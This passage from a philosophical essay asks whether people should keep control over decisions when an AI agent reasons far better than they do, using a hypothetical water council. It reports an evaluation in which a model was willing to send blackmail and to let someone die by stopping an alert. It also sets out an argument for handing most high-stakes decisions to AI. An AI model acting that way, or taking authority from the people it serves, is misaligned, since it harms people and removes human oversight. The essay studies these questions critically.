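| 80% | 1.39 | 7 | 77.5% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 8 | 79.6% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 9 | 80.7% | 95.0% |
| 98% | 3.89 | Not possible | 81.3% | 98.0% |

With an agent that is right 95 percent of the time, giving everyone one vote leads to about one extra wrong decision for every seven made. Under the weighted vote, including the residents would improve only about one decision in four thousand compared with letting the agent decide alone.

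These numbers, which look bad for the residents, depend on assumptions that mostly fail in moral matters. There are millions of ways to divide the water, and if the agent picked the two finalists, it influenced the result before anyone voted. The rule also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly ruining a farm is twice as bad as wrongly sparing it, eight residents are enough to stop a 95 percent agent from ruining one. But the council was set up to answer questions like whether it is twice as bad. The assumption that both plans start out equally likely to be right also raises a question for the council, because some residents will think a plan that bankrupts a family needs special justification.

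The residents live in the same valley and probably share many of its prejudices, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, which weakens their position. If all nine always made the same mistakes, their votes together should weigh only 0.405. A resident who votes with the agent because it is usually right adds no new evidence. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups can reason better than individual experts, which might help the residents. But Rost points out that Landemore assumes all participants have the same kind of mind, and nobody knows whether her argument holds when one of them doesn't.

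The most doubtful figure is the agent's own accuracy, because there is no answer key against which to check its moral judgments. If it is right about the wetland only 80 percent of the time, seven residents should be able to overrule it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) raises a related problem for people who defend democracy with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large groups of independent and fairly competent voters are very likely to be right. The theorem assumes that there is an objectively correct answer, but uncertainty about whether moral questions have one is among the main reasons for wanting a democratic decision. The argument for giving the agent extra weight has the same problem, since it also assumes a correct answer.

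Even if all the assumptions held, the rule would only give the most accurate way to count votes. A farmer could accept the arithmetic and still ask what gives the agent the right to decide.

### Whether a stronger mind judges better

Reasoning power clearly helps with parts of moral judgment. The agent noticed that the marsh feeds the wells, and it would probably notice if the council punished one farmer for a leak it had forgiven in another. Whether a stronger mind would be better at the rest depends partly on what moral truth is.

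Moral realists think moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a stronger mind might be better at discovering those facts, as it might be in mathematics. But moral reasoning has to start from judgments that some things matter, and more reasoning power may not correct a bad starting point. An agent that began by ignoring herons could consistently reach the wrong answer. Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to a culture or some other standpoint. If so, the agent might be right by its own standards, but that would not give the valley's residents a reason to obey it. It might still be better than the residents at working out what their own standards imply. Noncognitivists deny that moral claims are true or false, so for them it makes no literal sense to say that the agent is right 95 percent of the time.

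Lu separates the questions that arise if AI systems come to have their own ethics. People can ask about the nature of human ethics and of the AI's ethics, and an AI system could ask about both from its own perspective. Lu argues that existing theories of the nature of ethics focus on humans and might need substantial revision to fit these cases. For instance, a relativist who ties moral truth to culture would have to decide whether an agent trained on the writings of every culture belongs to any culture.

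Steingrüber and Baum conclude from this uncertainty that nobody can justify imposing values through AI simply by pointing to the moral facts, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. Democratic approaches try to provide the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum think that certainty about the facts would provide it, whereas Estlund thinks that even a pope who knew God's will directly could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. This disagreement may not matter much in the council's case. If only the agent can assess the evidence, the residents are as uncertain as before, and they can't use the agent's certainty to justify anything to the farmer.

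Tests of current systems don't settle whether they judge well. People preferred AI advice to an ethicist's in some studies, but those studies measured how good the advice seemed to readers. Consistency tests are better at exposing bad judgment. In one set of simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was much more willing to let someone die by stopping a life-saving alert than to send a blackmail message, though both served the same goal. It may have treated stopping the alert as more passive. Newer models may do better, but passing such a test would show only that a system's judgments are consistent with one another.

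People may also know things that the agent doesn't. Steingrüber and Baum examine the argument for democratic control that people know best what is good for them, or at least know it better than moral experts do. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, who voted for Brexit, says that other people always get the reasons for that vote wrong. The commenter therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could infer a person's real values from data such as votes. In response to the argument for democratic control, Steingrüber and Baum say that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and they also use Brexit as an example.

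The farmer probably knows best what losing his trees would mean to him. That is a good reason to ask him and believe him, but a weaker reason to let him decide, because an agent that listened carefully could take his answer into account. He also doesn't know from this how much his trees matter compared with the nurse's patients. His knowledge gives him a stronger claim to decide when the agent doesn't know what to ask, as when it classified his promise to his grandmother as attachment to property.

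### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher uses Estlund's work to argue against rule by algorithm, or "algocracy". Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they are made. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. Danaher argues that even if the real threat came from the programmers, who at least understand their own systems, their rule would also be an epistocracy. Even the programmers may not understand the result when many algorithms from different teams interact.

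Danaher weighs this threat against other things, because he thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. On his view, a court should not mistreat witnesses even if that would make its verdicts more accurate, and a respectful discussion is not enough to justify a disastrous decision. He accepts that algorithms could help understaffed tax agencies catch evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than officials with hidden biases do, although algorithms can be biased too.

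*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that decisions nobody can explain look arbitrary even when they are correct, so people stop recognising the government behind them as legitimate. This is a claim about what people believe, and it may overestimate how much they want reasons. In the laptop experiments, unexplained advice moved people about as much as well-explained advice, so a population could be quite content with an agent it had no way to question.

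Another argument, made in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), is that citizens authorise their leaders conditionally, as members of a community of relative equals. If they believed an adviser was superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment, and the authorisation would in practice become unconditional. The residents could still vote the agent out, but each might feel too ignorant to propose it.

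Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, replies to Danaher that comprehension is a matter of degree, so a lack of it counts against a decision's legitimacy without necessarily destroying it. Still, he argues that a government can't call an algorithm comprehensible merely because a citizen with enough time and money could learn to understand it, just as a town can't call a public consultation open to everyone if people can reach it only by helicopter. Few citizens would make the effort, because one informed vote rarely changes anything.

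Chomanski then compares algorithms with the officials they might replace. He imagines Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or when her polo team has unexpectedly lost, faults he takes from studies of real judges. She begins to consult a sage who never explains her advice, and independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate. When the auditors find that the sage alone is even more accurate, Oona starts deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski compares her with a queen who becomes equally accurate through experience, by developing a knack she can't put into words. He argues that if people would welcome that knack, they should also accept Oona's deference to the sage.

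Chomanski adds that human decisions are less transparent than they look. In one study of bail hearings, judges claimed to weigh many factors but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters also know little about how governments reach decisions, with or without algorithms. He concludes that voters may have little to lose from algocracy, and that it should be judged by whether it improves results. Evidence on accuracy gives him some support. Researchers confirmed the finding that the COMPAS software predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers, but it did better than people when they made the test more like real conditions.

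He is right that it would be unfair to compare real algorithms with ideal judges. But a stated reason can be useful even if it isn't what moved the judge, because other people can examine it, and an appeal court can overturn a verdict whose stated reasons don't support it. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the auditors could measure the sage's accuracy because each defendant either committed the crime or didn't, while nobody could audit the agent's verdict on the wetland in the same way. It also matters why people are ignorant. A citizen who ignores the tax code can start reading it when not knowing it starts to harm her, but the residents can't do this with the agent's reasoning.

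In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds, not that such rule would be legitimate. One possible ground is that people put the algorithm in charge and are still bound by their own obligations. If the town owes the farmer an explanation for taking his water, it still owes him one after it hands the decision to an agent whose explanations he can't follow.

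### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more promising for the agent, because it doesn't require people to understand the reasons for a command. His "service conception" holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. The farmers already have reason not to pump the wells dry in August. If they would avoid it more reliably by following the agent's pumping schedule than by trusting their own estimates, the schedule has authority over them, even if none of them knows how the agent produced it.

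People need to be able to judge whether an authority is helping them. Rost says that Raz limits his account to cases where they can assess its performance independently, and a capacity gap threatens that ability. The residents can assess the pumping schedule because they can see whether a well runs dry. Ten good schedules in a row would be strong evidence in the agent's favour, since an adviser who was right only 60 percent of the time would manage that about once in 165 attempts. Small differences take far longer to detect. An agent that is right 98 percent of the time makes an average of two mistakes in a hundred decisions, but one that is right 95 percent of the time still has about a 12 percent chance of making two or fewer. Under the voting rule, that difference determines whether nine united residents can ever win. They would need to score hundreds of decisions to detect it reliably,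 and they have no scores for moral decisions.

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff gives another reason to doubt that experts have general political authority. On his account, an expert's directives have authority over someone only if they compensate for that person's own unreliability, and they can't do this if the person finds it as hard to identify a reliable expert as to judge the question themselves. The farmer can tell a good pumping schedule from a bad one more easily than he can write one. But to tell whether the agent is a good judge of what people owe to wetlands, he would need views on the same question he was hoping to hand over.

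The agent might therefore have authority over some matters and none over others. Danaher credits Lippert-Rasmussen with observing that those who know best needn't be a permanent elite, since a group may judge better only about certain decisions and only for a while. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends rule by expert institutions in nonpolitical fields that become politically relevant, and groundwater seems to be such a field. But technical decisions are hard to separate from moral ones. If the only schedule that saves the wells also bankrupts the farm at the end of the river, the agent that chooses it has made both kinds of decision. The residents may not notice unless someone tells them what the second-best schedule would have done.

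Raz also exempts matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Marriage is an obvious example. A community's choice about which of its members should lose their livelihoods might be another, but the dialysis patients would probably disagree, because a bad decision could kill them.

### The case for handing over

Some writers want AI to make moral decisions even where people couldn't check them. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (published as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects AI systems to become more virtuous than people, because designers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. He also expects them to be more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that develop too quickly for human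 deliberation.

He would hand decisions to AI systems that examine moral arguments and change their minds, rather than to systems that simply preserve present human values. Nearly every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, and he thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first exception. Almost all sentient beings are wild animals, for example, yet most people have never thought about whether their suffering matters. The systems he wants would look for moral truths if there are any, and otherwise for a compromise among the views that people would hold after careful reflection. He guesses that a future nobody steered towards either goal would achieve less than 1 percent of the value of the best one.

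The valley example gives his argument some support. Herons and people not yet born have no seat on the council, and perhaps only the birdwatcher, out of nine residents, would speak up for the marsh. If each person knows their own interests best, a group may neglect the interests of everyone outside it. The agent may have been right to give the marsh more water than the birdwatcher had asked for.

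Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for handing decisions over to AI systems. People should first have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. The systems should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They should also avoid making their current values permanent and should already have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. He thinks current models are too incoherent to qualify.

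These conditions would rule out many bad handovers, but the one about philosophy would be hard to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI system is better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers can say whether they find its arguments impressive, but they disagree with one another about most of the questions it would have to settle.

He also considers a hybrid in which people take advice from AI and keep the final say. He compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. In chess, though, people know who the better player is. His stronger argument against the hybrid is that people tend to reject the advice they most need. A society readily corrects the errors it doesn't mind correcting, so the errors that remain are mostly ones it wants to keep. A slaveholding society with an excellent AI adviser might have followed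 its advice on roads but refused to abolish slavery. This is a drawback of leaving people in charge, and it is hard for them to notice because refusing good advice that offends them looks the same to them as refusing bad advice.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humanity. He argues that people already hand power to elected representatives, that children can't vote, and that taking part may be valuable only because of the decisions it leads to. But voters can judge and replace their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. He also expects future digital minds to vastly outnumber humans, so wiser decisions might benefit billions of beings for every person who lost a vote. That argument depends on digital minds being sentient and on AI looking after them better than people would, and it has little bearing on decisions about a reservoir.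 He suggests a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe, which would leave the council in control of the water.

He also argues that if taking decisions away from people is seriously wrong, a morally superior AI would realise this and let them decide. That may be true, but the residents would then be relying on the AI to judge whether it has the right to rule them.

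Several readers worried about who would control the systems. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that companies and states could use AI systems to capture every institution, because they can rewrite the systems. The author answered that systems under such influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The commenter replied that a company or state could make them virtuous to encourage a handover, then seize control afterwards. Testing the systems for virtue beforehand wouldn't prevent that. As a safeguard, the essay proposes requiring the leading models from different companies to agree on a plan before governments act on it. This would make it harder for one company to cheat, but the agreement would be weaker evidence that the plan was right, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. If they always did, their agreement would be no better evidence than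 one model's judgment.

Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handover reversible through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. He doubts that keeping humans in charge for now is safer, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. One difference between the choices is that residents who still run the council can hand it to the agent next year if the evidence improves. If they had handed it over ten years ago, they could still legally take it back, but they would be out of practice at dividing water and might depend on the agent to tell them whether it was still doing a good job.

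## Whether equal standing requires roughly equal minds

The residents could lose control of the water even if nobody claims the agent has a right to rule them. Courts can protect an adult who can't understand decisions about money, housing or medical treatment by taking those decisions away, and most people accept this in at least some cases. If the AI agent's reasoning is as far beyond the nine residents as a mortgage is beyond a six-year-old, the town might decide they need protecting too.

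### The farm and the city

The American philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this possibility in a 2009 chapter on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or implants to improve people's thinking. Wikler accepts that a society can give all competent adults the same rights even though their mental abilities have never been equal. He asks what would happen to those rights if being competent became much harder.

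A blog post called *Future Incompetence* quotes his main example. People with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities may not seem slow to themselves while they live on certain farms, but they do as soon as they move to a city. Their minds are the same as before, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. They now need supervision, and the people who supervise them take away some of their rights. Wikler's argument extends this to everyone else:

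- A society may limit the liberties of people who can't safely manage the tasks it sets them.
- The difficulty of those tasks depends on how the majority has arranged the society.
- A majority with greatly enhanced minds could arrange it so that today's normal adults couldn't manage.
- That majority could then limit the liberties of today's normal adults, for their own good.

Wikler thinks that, at least in some circumstances, the enhanced would be within their rights to supervise the unenhanced. He suspects that people who find this alarming may object only because, for once, they would be the ones under supervision.

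Something similar could happen in the valley without any enhancement. Suppose the farms start trading water through contracts that AI agents write, with payments that depend on thousands of measurements. A farmer could sign a contract without realising that he would lose his land if the spring were dry. A kind judge might appoint an AI guardian to sign for him. He would keep the farm and might end up richer, but he would no longer be allowed to sell his own water.

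The argument assumes that a majority may make its society as complicated as it likes. Wikler supports this by pointing out that nobody thinks the right to run one's own life rules out every arrangement that puts less talented people at a disadvantage. He must be right, because otherwise cities would be unjust. But some of these arrangements may be unacceptable. A water contract, for example, may be complicated only because that suits whoever wrote it, whereas a city brings hospitals and jobs to millions. An arrangement needs a better justification if it makes more people incompetent or takes more away from them.

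This makes the argument weaker for AI than for enhanced humans. In Wikler's case, most people benefit from the harder society because most people are enhanced. If AI agents have no interests of their own, nobody can defend an unreadable contract by saying it suits the agents. The contract would have to benefit people, nearly all of whom would no longer be competent to sign it. Some of them might still accept that in exchange for cheaper water.

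Wikler's argument also applies more easily to the farmer's contract than to his seat on the council. A guardian protects him from his own mistakes, but his vote also affects the dialysis patients. Taking away his vote for their sake would have to rest on the argument for epistocracy, with all its difficulties.

### A liberal reply

Gentzel answers Wikler with what he calls the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". Classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good. According to Gentzel, it does not let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. The gap between two minds would then be irrelevant, because a normal adult is competent and remains so however intelligent others become.

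Existing law partly supports this reply. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity, and a person who can understand an explanation in simple language counts as understanding the relevant information. Neither rule depends on how well someone else would have decided. Consumer law is similar. Few borrowers understand every clause of a mortgage, and governments respond by regulating lenders rather than appointing guardians for borrowers.

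But competence is always competence to do a particular thing. The farmer understands what it means to sell water, but he can't understand this contract, however simply someone explains it. Letting him sign may lose him his farm, while taking away his right to sign concedes Wikler's argument. The best liberal answer is to change the contract. The town could require that any agreement that might cost people their land be one they can understand. Gentzel therefore seems right that a normal adult shouldn't be put under guardianship merely because cleverer minds exist, but the reply also needs a limit on how difficult those minds may make ordinary life.

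The English act contains another safeguard, which protects people better from comparison with AI than from comparison with enhanced humans. The act applies only to people with an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and what counts as an impairment depends partly on what is normal for people. After two generations of enhancement, doctors might regard the accountant's memory as impaired, but the fact that an AI agent remembers more would not give them a reason to do so.

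### Equality above a threshold

Gentzel's reply depends on a threshold of competence that stays fixed. Philosophers have also used thresholds to explain why people are equal despite large differences in their abilities. John Rawls bases equality on a "range property", which people either have or lack, even though it depends on abilities that come in degrees. All points inside a circle, for example, are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the centre. A driving licence works similarly, giving a brilliant driver and a mediocre one the same right to use the road.

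Rawls bases equal standing on two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly a view of what makes a life worth living. Anyone who has both to the minimum degree is a full and equal member of society, so the nurse qualifies even if the birdwatcher is a fairer judge than she is.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could in principle have both moral powers without being sentient, and would then be a person on Rawls's account. They don't think any current system has these powers, or that they will emerge unless developers deliberately build them in. On their view, a system would need only roughly the general ability of an ordinary human. If so, exceeding that level would not give the valley's agent higher standing than the residents. But they don't think equal persons must always be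 treated identically. Artificial persons would differ from humans in what keeps them in existence and in why they cooperate, so a society might owe them different things. That leaves open whether they should vote on the same terms as humans.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise someone above the moral status of a person, where moral status means how much a being counts in its own right compared with others. He favours a threshold view, on which moral status depends on whether a being can reason about what to do and take part in holding others accountable. Once a being can do these things, doing them better does not raise its status. He points out that people already vary widely in these abilities, and nobody is tempted to rank their moral status accordingly.

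If a difference in reasoning explains why a person counts for more than a sheep, it seems arbitrary for a threshold view to ignore smaller differences in reasoning between people. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, answers that part of respecting people is not acting on assessments of their basic abilities as agents, as long as those abilities are above a minimum. He doesn't deny that the differences exist. Carter calls this "opacity respect", and *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* describes it as a kind of "evaluative abstinence". If a clerk at a polling station gave each voter a logic puzzle and weighted their votes by the results, the voters could feel insulted even if the puzzle were an excellent test of reasoning.

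People assess one another's abilities all the time, and a council has to know whose forecasts to trust. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) responds to a critic who thought the account would forbid such everyday judgments. Carter distinguishes two versions of the account. One applies only to how the state treats its citizens. The other also forbids individuals to act on assessments of each other's basic abilities, and requires the state to ignore some less basic ones as well. Either version would probably count against weighting the residents' votes by how well they reason, since the council is a public body. But neither version seems to stop the agent from checking the accountant's forecasts against the meter.

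Carter's account has an advantage when applied to AI, because it doesn't depend on ignorance of how well people reason. An AI agent could probably measure the residents' reasoning far more precisely than any polling clerk, and it would still have a reason not to use the measurement. But a good explanation has to suit the listener. If the agent explains the wells one way to the accountant and another way to the farmer, it has judged how much each can follow, and both would be worse off if it refused to make that judgment. The council could let the agent use such judgments to decide how to explain something, but not to decide whose objections deserve an answer.

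Opacity respect governs how others treat the residents but doesn't change what the residents can do. Even if the agent tactfully ignores that none of them can follow the argument about the wetland, they still can't follow it.

### Beings that might count for more than people

Even if all persons have equal moral status, there might be another threshold higher up. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) borrows a distinction between strong and weak thresholds from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements have no effect, but very large ones might. Agar compares this to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Stronger and weaker students in the intermediate class get the same lessons, but a student who improves enough will move up. The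 equality of existing humans is consistent with either kind of threshold, because they might all be in the intermediate class.

Agar thinks there is probably a moral status higher than that of persons. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and he sees no upper limit to how far practical reasoning could improve. He argues that it would be surprising if three levels fell within the range we know and none lay beyond it. He admits that this is a small sample. The sample is also misleading, since each step up seems to add a new kind of capacity. Sheep can feel and rocks can't, and persons can reason about what they owe one another, which takes more than a greater degree of a sheep's intelligence.

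McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects Buchanan is right that improving the capacities people already have would not raise their status. But he thinks enough improvement might produce new capacities, such as experiencing other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which could be a better basis for morality than empathy. He calls beings with such new capacities "supra-persons". He supposes, for the sake of argument, that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about a thousand others from murder. Saving 900 supra-persons might then be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, while killing a supra-person might require saving 2,000 ordinary people. McMahan says these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that nobody could ever rank above us "too congenial to be true".

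In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might matter more than a human. One is to have much more of something that already seems to matter, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish. Schwitzgebel doubts that this would be enough, because people who are more rational than their neighbours, or who feel greater joy and misery, don't deserve more consideration. There is plausibly a level that is good enough for full standing. He allows exceptions if the difference were so large that it became a difference in kind, or if the being had so much at stake that its interests outweighed ours in practice, despite its equal formal status.

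A being might also have some capacity that humans can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel admits that he can describe this possibility only in the abstract. He thinks people have the most trouble dismissing it if they believe that moral standing depends on several things, because they have no clear reason to think humans have all of them.

His remaining route doesn't require anyone to be superior. An AI person might split into a hundred copies and later merge some of them, and there may be no correct answer to how many people it is. It would then be unclear how to apply "one person, one vote". On the water council, ninety-nine copies of the agent could ask for seats of their own. The town could attach the vote to the seat, whatever occupies it, but if the copies needed water, it would be much harder to decide how many shares the hundred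 of them deserved.

None of these routes would give the agent a better claim to decide. A higher moral status would make its interests count for more, but it would not make its opinions more accurate. A being capable of enormous pleasure might be bad at dividing water, while the valley's agent reasons superbly and may have no interests at all.

### Equal status and an equal say

Equal status doesn't guarantee an equal say. Killing a child is at least as wrong as killing an adult, but children can't vote. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that most people think normal adults are entitled to set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Far more capable beings might claim the same right over us. They could introduce political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary people to understand, and ordinary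 people would then have no effective part in the system that mattered most.

A threshold can therefore protect some things better than others. Buchanan's would stop anyone from treating the residents as lesser beings. Rawls's would also give them political rights, including a vote, as full and equal members of society. But equal participation also depends on whether the residents understand enough to use their votes effectively, and no threshold can secure that by declaring them equal.

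Whoever sets the threshold also has considerable power. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), limited his principle of liberty to people "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". The nine residents would easily meet that standard, but Mill thought whole societies fell short of it, and he defended despotism as a way to govern them if it aimed at their improvement. He worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and the people he judged unready for liberty had no say in where he drew the line.

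Agar argues that if enhanced beings are sincere, we should defer to their views about moral status, as mathematics students defer to people who are plainly better at mathematics. He still finds it absurd that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but believes it because better mathematicians do. On the council, this would mean asking the agent whether the residents are entitled to overrule it. But a student can work through the proof, or at least see that rival mathematicians all accept it, while the residents have no comparable evidence that the agent is right about their standing.

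The sincerity condition is also hard to check. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue that enhancement could make people better citizens, but they also consider the danger that unequal access would produce an elite that used its political expertise to serve itself. Such an elite would have a motive to raise the threshold. By assumption, the valley's agent has no such motive, but its owners might.

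Agar concludes that nobody should create beings of higher status. He assumes that these beings would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserved, but he still expects ordinary people to suffer, because it might be permissible to sacrifice them for the benefit of their superiors, as humans now sacrifice monkeys in medical research. A more modest precaution for the council would be to fix the voting threshold before the agent arrives and let nobody raise it afterwards.

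Another option is to set no threshold for voting. In 2013 the United Nations committee on the rights of persons with disabilities considered the case of six people with intellectual disabilities who had lost the vote in Hungary because they were under guardianship. The committee held that taking away someone's vote because of a disability is discrimination, even after an individual assessment. The European Court of Human Rights in effect disagreed in 2021, when it accepted that Spain could remove a woman's vote after a court had assessed her. The committee's view would protect the residents best, because nobody could take away their votes by showing that the agent reasons better. It is also easier to defend if voting is partly a way for people to protect their own interests, and not just a way to find the right answer.

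### People who already live with a gap

People with intellectual disabilities already live among others who can follow arguments that they can't, and who write the rules. Their situation is the closest existing one to that of humans living with a much more capable AI. Many disability theorists accept Wikler's observation that competence depends on the surroundings, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If someone's surroundings make them incompetent, society should change those surroundings or give the person enough help to live in them.

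The philosopher Amandine Catala argued in a 2020 article that theories of epistemic injustice had left out people with intellectual disabilities by concentrating on propositional knowledge, which can be stated in sentences. Her pluralist account of epistemic agency, roughly the ability to take part in gaining, using and sharing knowledge, includes other kinds of knowing as well. Someone may know how to do a thing, or what an experience is like, without being able to put it into an argument. On this account, people with intellectual disabilities are epistemic agents, so others can wrong them as knowers. Failing to see them as knowers at all is itself an injustice, which Catala calls metaepistemic.

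Suppose one of the nine residents is a man with Down syndrome who sorts fruit in the packing shed. He can't read the hydrologist's charts, but he knows how the shed works and which of his colleagues would struggle most if it closed. He may also know better than anyone else on the council what it is like to have cleverer people make decisions about his life in words he can't follow.

On Catala's account, the other residents also have something to contribute, even when they can't follow the agent's argument. The farmer's feel for his trees counts as knowledge whether or not he can defend it in debate. But he still couldn't tell whether the agent had used that knowledge properly.

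Supported decision-making offers more practical help. A guardian makes decisions for a disabled person, whereas a supporter helps the person understand the choices, work out what they want and communicate it, but leaves the decision to them. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2013, a judge in Virginia ruled that Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old woman with Down syndrome, could leave a group home and live with friends, as she wanted. He made the friends her guardians for one year only, so that she could then make her own decisions with their support.

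On the council, a friend could go through the papers with the man from the packing shed before each meeting, using pictures and short sentences, and then help him ask his questions. If the residents think he should have this help and a vote despite the gap between his reasoning and theirs, they would find it hard to accept losing their own votes because of the gap between their reasoning and the agent's. The comparison also shows a danger, since a supporter who chooses what to explain can steer the result. The convention therefore requires safeguards against undue influence.

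McMahan's work makes it harder for the residents to defend their seats on the grounds that they are intelligent enough. He writes about people whose mental capacities are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals, a far more severe limitation than that of the man from the packing shed. Most people believe that these human beings have the same moral status as everyone else, but also that animals count for less because of their lower mental capacities. McMahan doesn't think anyone has reconciled these beliefs. If the residents base their claim on ability, they seem to abandon people with the most severe disabilities. If they say that ability is irrelevant, no agent can outrank them by thinking better, but they have to explain why the herons don't get a vote. They could reply that the council's decisions bind people and not herons, and that those who have to obey a decision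 have a special claim to take part in it. That would explain who gets a vote, but not why a heron's life should matter less than a human being's.

Humans facing AI would be in a different position from disabled people today. Disabled people have faced a long history of confinement, forced sterilisation and contempt, and the residents have faced nothing like it from AI. Disabled people are a minority, but their parents, friends and doctors are among the people who write the rules, and anyone in the majority could become disabled, for example after a stroke. No AI agent has a human child or could become a human farmer. The residents do have one advantage, since they still hold a majority on the council and can remove the agent.

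Supported decision-making also mainly concerns a person's own life. A supporter tries to discover what Hatch wants, and her wishes largely settle questions such as where she should live. The farmer's wishes, however, don't settle how much water he should get. A supporter could help him state his claim, but the farmer would also have to weigh it against the nurse's, and the agent's reasoning about that might confuse his supporter as much as it confused him.

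The most important difference is who can check the support. If the friend misreads a chart and misleads the man from the packing shed, the nurse can look at the chart and correct her. The friend and several others in the room understand both the original and the simple version. But when the agent shortens its own reasoning for the nine residents, no human understands the original well enough to tell them what the agent left out.

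## Remedies that help people understand and reply

Some remedies leave the council's seats and votes unchanged and try to help people understand, or at least answer, an AI system's proposals. In his 2016 essay on government by algorithm, Danaher considers four such remedies and doubts that any would be enough alone.

### Danaher's four proposals

In human review, a person checks an algorithm's decisions and can override them, as European law has required for some automated decisions since the 1990s. This would restore people's power to object and to correct mistakes if the reviewer can follow the algorithm, but Danaher points out that the reviewer often can't. If the law allowed only algorithms that experts can follow, citizens and courts would depend on those experts, and a human elite would replace the machine. On the council, a hydrologist could review the agent's forecasts of river levels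 but not its principle of fair risk.

Cognitive enhancement would change the people instead of the system. Danaher earlier proposed it as a way to help people process more information, remember more and control distorting emotions. In principle it could help at every stage of a discussion. He now finds the proposal unpersuasive because of Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which raises people to about the level of the best human minds, and radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Modest enhancement might bring the nine residents level with one another and with any hydrologist, but it would not help them with an argument that even the best human minds cannot follow.

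Implants have advanced since 2016, but mostly for purposes other than improving how people think. In January 2024 the company Neuralink put a chip in the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, to let him control a computer. He used it to move a cursor and play chess online.

A third proposal is "sousveillance", which means watching the authorities from below with one's own cameras and sensors. Steve Mann, its best-known advocate, argues that people who can bring full documentary evidence to an official are less at the official's mercy. In 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd. Her video discredited the police's first account of a "medical incident" because anyone could see what it showed. A farmer with his own river gauge could catch a false reading, which would help the council at the review stage. But Danaher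 objects that such devices only collect data, and the farmer would still have to understand the reasoning that used it.

Danaher's remaining proposal is to give everyone a personal AI partner that can analyse other algorithms for them. He expected the benefits to go mainly to companies and governments with large datasets, and he noted that most people would have to rely on others to build their partner. Chatbots have since made such a partner cheap. The accountant can now give a chatbot the agent's proposal and ask for objections, but she still depends on the company that made the chatbot.

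He also doubts that a partner would keep its owner involved, and gives chess as an example. When he was writing, teams of a human and a computer played the best chess. The strongest human players didn't always make the best partners because they overruled the computer too often, and the successful teams deferred to it more. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a move, most games between top players now end in draws.

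A farmer with an AI assistant might likewise do best by passing on whatever it suggested. Some philosophers would say that he still understands the argument, because a tool that someone relies on closely enough can become part of their mind. Danaher replies that taking part in public decisions requires conscious understanding, and a person using a calculator doesn't consciously follow its steps. Merging people with the algorithms might supply that understanding, but he considers this highly speculative and is unsure whether people would remain separate individuals.

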